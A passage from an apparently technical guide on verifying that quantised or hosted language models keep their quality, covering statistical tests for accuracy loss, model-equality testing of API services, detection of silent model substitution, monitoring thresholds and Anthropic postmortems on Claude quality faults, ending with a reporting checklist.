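- The pooled test adds up drops and gains across all tasks. It works best when the damage is widespread.
- The max-drop test takes the task with the strongest evidence of loss and simulates how strong that evidence would be by chance. It works best when one task is damaged.
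- Fisher's method combines the p-values from all tasks, and falls between the other two.

They report damage if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false alarm rate to 15%. Their abstract states that the tests can confidently detect a loss of 0.3%. The p-values for that result, from Llama-3.3-70B with an 8-bit cache, were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% would require a p-value below 0.017, which none of the tests gave, so the evidence for that loss is weaker than the abstract suggests.

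If an operator chooses among 20 copies that are all exactly at the limit, one or more may well pass by luck. The operator should therefore choose a copy using one set of questions and run the acceptance test on another.

### Checking that a hosted service still runs the approved model

An operator who uses a hosted model cannot inspect its weights, and the provider may change them or the software without notice. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) propose comparing replies from the service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the weights are not public, the operator can use replies saved from the service at the time of approval as the reference.

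The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose two 50-token replies from the reference share 12 tokens on average, two from the service also share 12, and a reply from the reference shares 9 with a reply from the service. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. A permutation test, like the one by Rauba and colleagues, then shows whether chance could explain that distance.

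The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking, using about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models, and testing each service cost less than a dollar. It could also use replies to Wikipedia prompts to detect fine-tuning on programming data.

Later studies found weaknesses in the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that its power to detect quantisation of smaller models was below 0.2 and often near 0.05, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. It also found large distances between the outputs of services running the same model, probably because their software differed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether the substitution of a 4-bit model for a 16-bit one could be detected depended on the model and the prompts. An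 operator can measure the test's power beforehand by running it on a copy known to be quantised.

Detection is harder if only some requests go to another model. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, and each of its replies has a chance q of revealing it, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing reply is about

ln(20) / (ε × q)

With ε at 10% and q at 20%, that is 150 requests. Replies from the advertised model can also look suspicious, so the number needed is higher. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that legitimate differences in temperature, repetition penalties or default system prompts shift a whole batch of replies, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that are unusual for the advertised one.

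Frequent checks need cheaper methods. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests one token at a time and compares its average log-probability with earlier values. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning and cost a thousandth as much as existing methods. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which two or more tokens tie for most probable, because a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears. Such sensitive tests will also flag harmless changes, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the acceptance test to see whether quality has fallen.

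A weekly check at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Dividing 5% by 52 gives a threshold of about 0.1% for each check.

Quality can also fall without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three software faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a random sample of 200 requests has a 20% chance of containing no affected ones. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a far higher share of their requests affected. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In response, the company developed more sensitive evaluations and decided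 to run them continuously on production systems.

In spring 2026, users again reported worse results, this time from the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to a lower default reasoning effort, a fault that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. The model service was unaffected, so checking it alone would not have revealed these problems. Operators therefore need to test the complete product as well, with its instructions and settings.

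### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact releases, quantisation method, bit widths of weights, activations and cache, and any fine-tuning data and settings |
| Set-up | Hardware, serving software, batch size, decoding settings and length limit |
| Prompts | Source, number, languages, format instructions, and any use in calibration or training |
| Noise floor | Flips between repeated runs of each model in the same set-up |
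| Acceptance limits | Margins, confidence level, power, and the date the operator fixed them |
| Accuracy | Both scores, drops and gains separately, and the interval for the difference |
| Task groups | The same figures for every group, including any that failed |
| Fixed behaviours | Number of prompts and every new failure |
| Free text | Measure of meaning, its agreement with human labels, and its false alarm rate |
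| Perturbed inputs | Kinds and strength of change, search limits and attempts, and scores with and without the changes |
| Divergence | KL or total variation, the text used, and the number of tokens kept |
| Selection | Number of copies tried, and whether the final test used new questions |
| Decision | Accepted, rejected or undecided, with the reason |
| Monitoring | Checks on the live product, their frequency, the alarm threshold, and the version to restore if the model fails |
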